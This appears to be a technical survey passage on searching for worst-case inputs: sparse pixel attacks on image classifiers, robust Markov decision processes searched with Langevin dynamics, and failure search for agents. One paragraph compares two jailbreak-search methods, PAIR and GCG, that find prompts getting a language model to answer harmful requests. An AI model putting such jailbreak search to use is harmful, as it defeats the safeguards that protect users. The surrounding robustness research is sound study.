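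GRS uses a temperature of T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, because the gradient predicts removals better. On the four robust ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals but only 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. On two of these classifiers, the gradient predicted that adding the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels would reduce the correct label's lead by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them increased it by 0.02 to 0.05. With T = 1 for additions, two test models still classified 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

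The main comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. On 17 of them, GRS matched or beat the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack and was at most one percentage point weaker than its three attacks combined. Compared with the combined attacks, GRS was significantly stronger on eight settings, not significantly different on nine, and weaker on one, the classifier trained for l2 robustness in the table. GRS also took less time, needing 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, while the three older attacks together needed 527 to 699.

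Removing one part of GRS at a time shows that most of its strength comes from checking the true loss. When it accepted every proposal without this check, 9 to 29 percentage points more images survived. Removing the gradient made a smaller difference, with 1.3 to 5.9 points more images surviving on the five CIFAR-10 settings tested. This comparison somewhat favours the gradient because both versions take the same number of steps, even though a step with a backward pass takes about three times as much computation as one without.

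There is no explanation yet for why GRS left 3.4 points fewer images correctly classified than Sparse-RS did on the TRADES-trained classifier, where measurements of single changes suggest that the gradient doesn't help. The attacks also still miss some images that can be misclassified. On the XCiT, 26.4% of images stayed correctly classified under GRS and 28.4% under sparse-AutoAttack, but only 23.4% did under both, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 23.4%.

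Text is also discrete, so a norm ball can surround only a language model's embeddings of the text, and a damaging point in that ball may not correspond to any real text. For searches over real prompts, Robey compared PAIR, in which a second language model proposes prompts without gradients, with GCG, which uses gradients and needs access to the model's weights. On a benchmark of harmful requests, PAIR on average took 34 seconds and cost about three cents to find a prompt that worked, while GCG needed specialised hardware and generally much more time and memory.

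### Agents and uncertain environments

For an agent that acts over many steps, the search may look for a starting situation in which the agent fails. In 2019, Uesato and colleagues studied this in simulated driving and simulated humanoid control. Testing agents in random situations could miss failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computation as the training had used. A good agent fails so rarely that there is little information to guide a search. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on failures of weaker agents, which fail more often, and used it to choose situations for testing the final agent. This found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

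The environment may also be uncertain. A Markov decision process describes it by the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. In the robust version, these probabilities can vary within an uncertainty set, and the worst-case loss is the highest expected long-run loss of a given policy over that set. Efficient methods exist for many sets that limit each state's probabilities separately, but finding the worst case is NP-hard when the limits link different states, even if the set is a polyhedron. Linked limits are natural when the probabilities are estimated from data, because the smallest confidence sets for large samples are ellipsoids that link all the states.

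Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, search these sets with projected Langevin dynamics. This is projected gradient ascent with random noise added to each step:

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + η × gradient of L at xₜ + √(2η/β) × w )

Here x is the list of uncertain parameters, η is the step size, and w contains a fresh standard normal draw for each parameter. A larger β means less noise. The noise lets the search move downhill, so it can leave a local maximum. With small steps and enough time, the search visits each point with a frequency roughly proportional to exp(β × L), so for large β it spends most of its time near the highest points of the whole set.

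For example, the earlier loss x² − 0.5x has its true maximum at x = −1 and a lower one at x = 1. Ordinary ascent from a random start finds the true maximum 62.5% of the time. With noise and β = 5, the search eventually spends about 99% of its time on the correct side. When the loss is summed over 20 independent coordinates, the noisy search has all 20 on the correct side about 77% of the time, while ordinary ascent gets all 20 right in one run in 12,000. The noise keeps the search slightly below the peak, but a short final ascent without noise reaches it.

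Less noise keeps the search closer to the peak but makes it slower to leave the wrong side. To get from x = 1 to x = −1, the search must pass through x = 0.25, where the loss is 0.56 lower than at x = 1. Raising β from 5 to 20 makes such crossings thousands of times rarer.

Li and colleagues prove that the average loss of the final point comes within any chosen error of the true maximum if the uncertainty set is convex and bounded, β is large enough, the step size is below 1/2 and the search runs long enough. The loss must also be smooth, which it is for these decision processes. By Markov's inequality, if the average shortfall is at most 0.01, a single run has at least a 90% chance of falling short by less than 0.1.

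However, the guaranteed number of steps grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters, as expected for an NP-hard problem. The theorem also leaves some constants unspecified, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

Li and colleagues also give a faster Frank-Wolfe method with no added noise. It stops within a constant times 1/ε² steps, where ε is the chosen tolerance. If every state remains reachable from every other, the method falls short of the true worst case by at most a constant times (2ε + r), where r measures how strongly the joint limit connects the states. When each state has its own limit, r is zero and the method can get as close to the true worst case as desired. Otherwise, the r term remains in the bound however long the method runs.

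Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the Langevin search to choose repair policies for a machine, a problem with ten states and two actions. Their method won more often than two alternatives when they had up to about 400 observations, but its performance deteriorated with very little data, despite the search's global guarantee and the small size of the problem. They suspect that the search then misses the worst case, because less data means a larger uncertainty set.

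### Dimension, gradient quality and cost

In the sparse attacks, random search lost its advantage over gradient steps as the number of pixels it could change increased. On the five ImageNet classifiers, Sparse-RS was stronger than sparse PGD on four with 20 pixels, on two with 50, and on none with 100. For one robust network, Sparse-RS left 19.8% of images correctly classified with 20 pixels, compared with 27.2% for sparse PGD. With 100 pixels, it left 5.7%, compared with 4.5%. Both attacks had 10,000 steps at every pixel limit, so at higher limits random search had to find a larger number of useful pixels with the same number of queries.

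Before choosing a method, one can measure the quality of the gradient by comparing the changes in loss it predicts with the true changes. Across the 12 CIFAR-10 models in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the correlation between the two for removing pixels was at least 0.36 on the five models where sparse PGD won and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won. This threshold does not carry over to ImageNet, where Sparse-RS won with 50 pixels on two classifiers that had correlations of about 0.65. A gradient that is useful for choosing which pixels to drop can still be a poor guide to which ones to add.

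A gradient step takes about as much computation as three queries, so random search needs less computation per step. But one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel, which would take thousands of queries to estimate separately. Running times also depend on the program. In the CIFAR-10 timings, the official version of Sparse-RS took 277 to 423 seconds per 1,000 images and one version of sparse PGD took 117 to 172, although the computation counts suggest that Sparse-RS would be faster. These comparisons matter less if a simulator or remote model provides no gradients, because only searches based on outputs are possible.

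The shape of the set determines whether small steps can reach the worst case. A norm ball contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a search can move between them in steps short enough for the gradient to be accurate. If an attack may change only one pixel, it can move gradually from one pixel to another only by going back through the original image, where the loss is usually low. A search that stays in the set and only increases the loss can't follow that path, so it has to jump from one pixel to the other. The gradient is unreliable over that distance, so the search has to compute the true loss to check whether the jump increased it.
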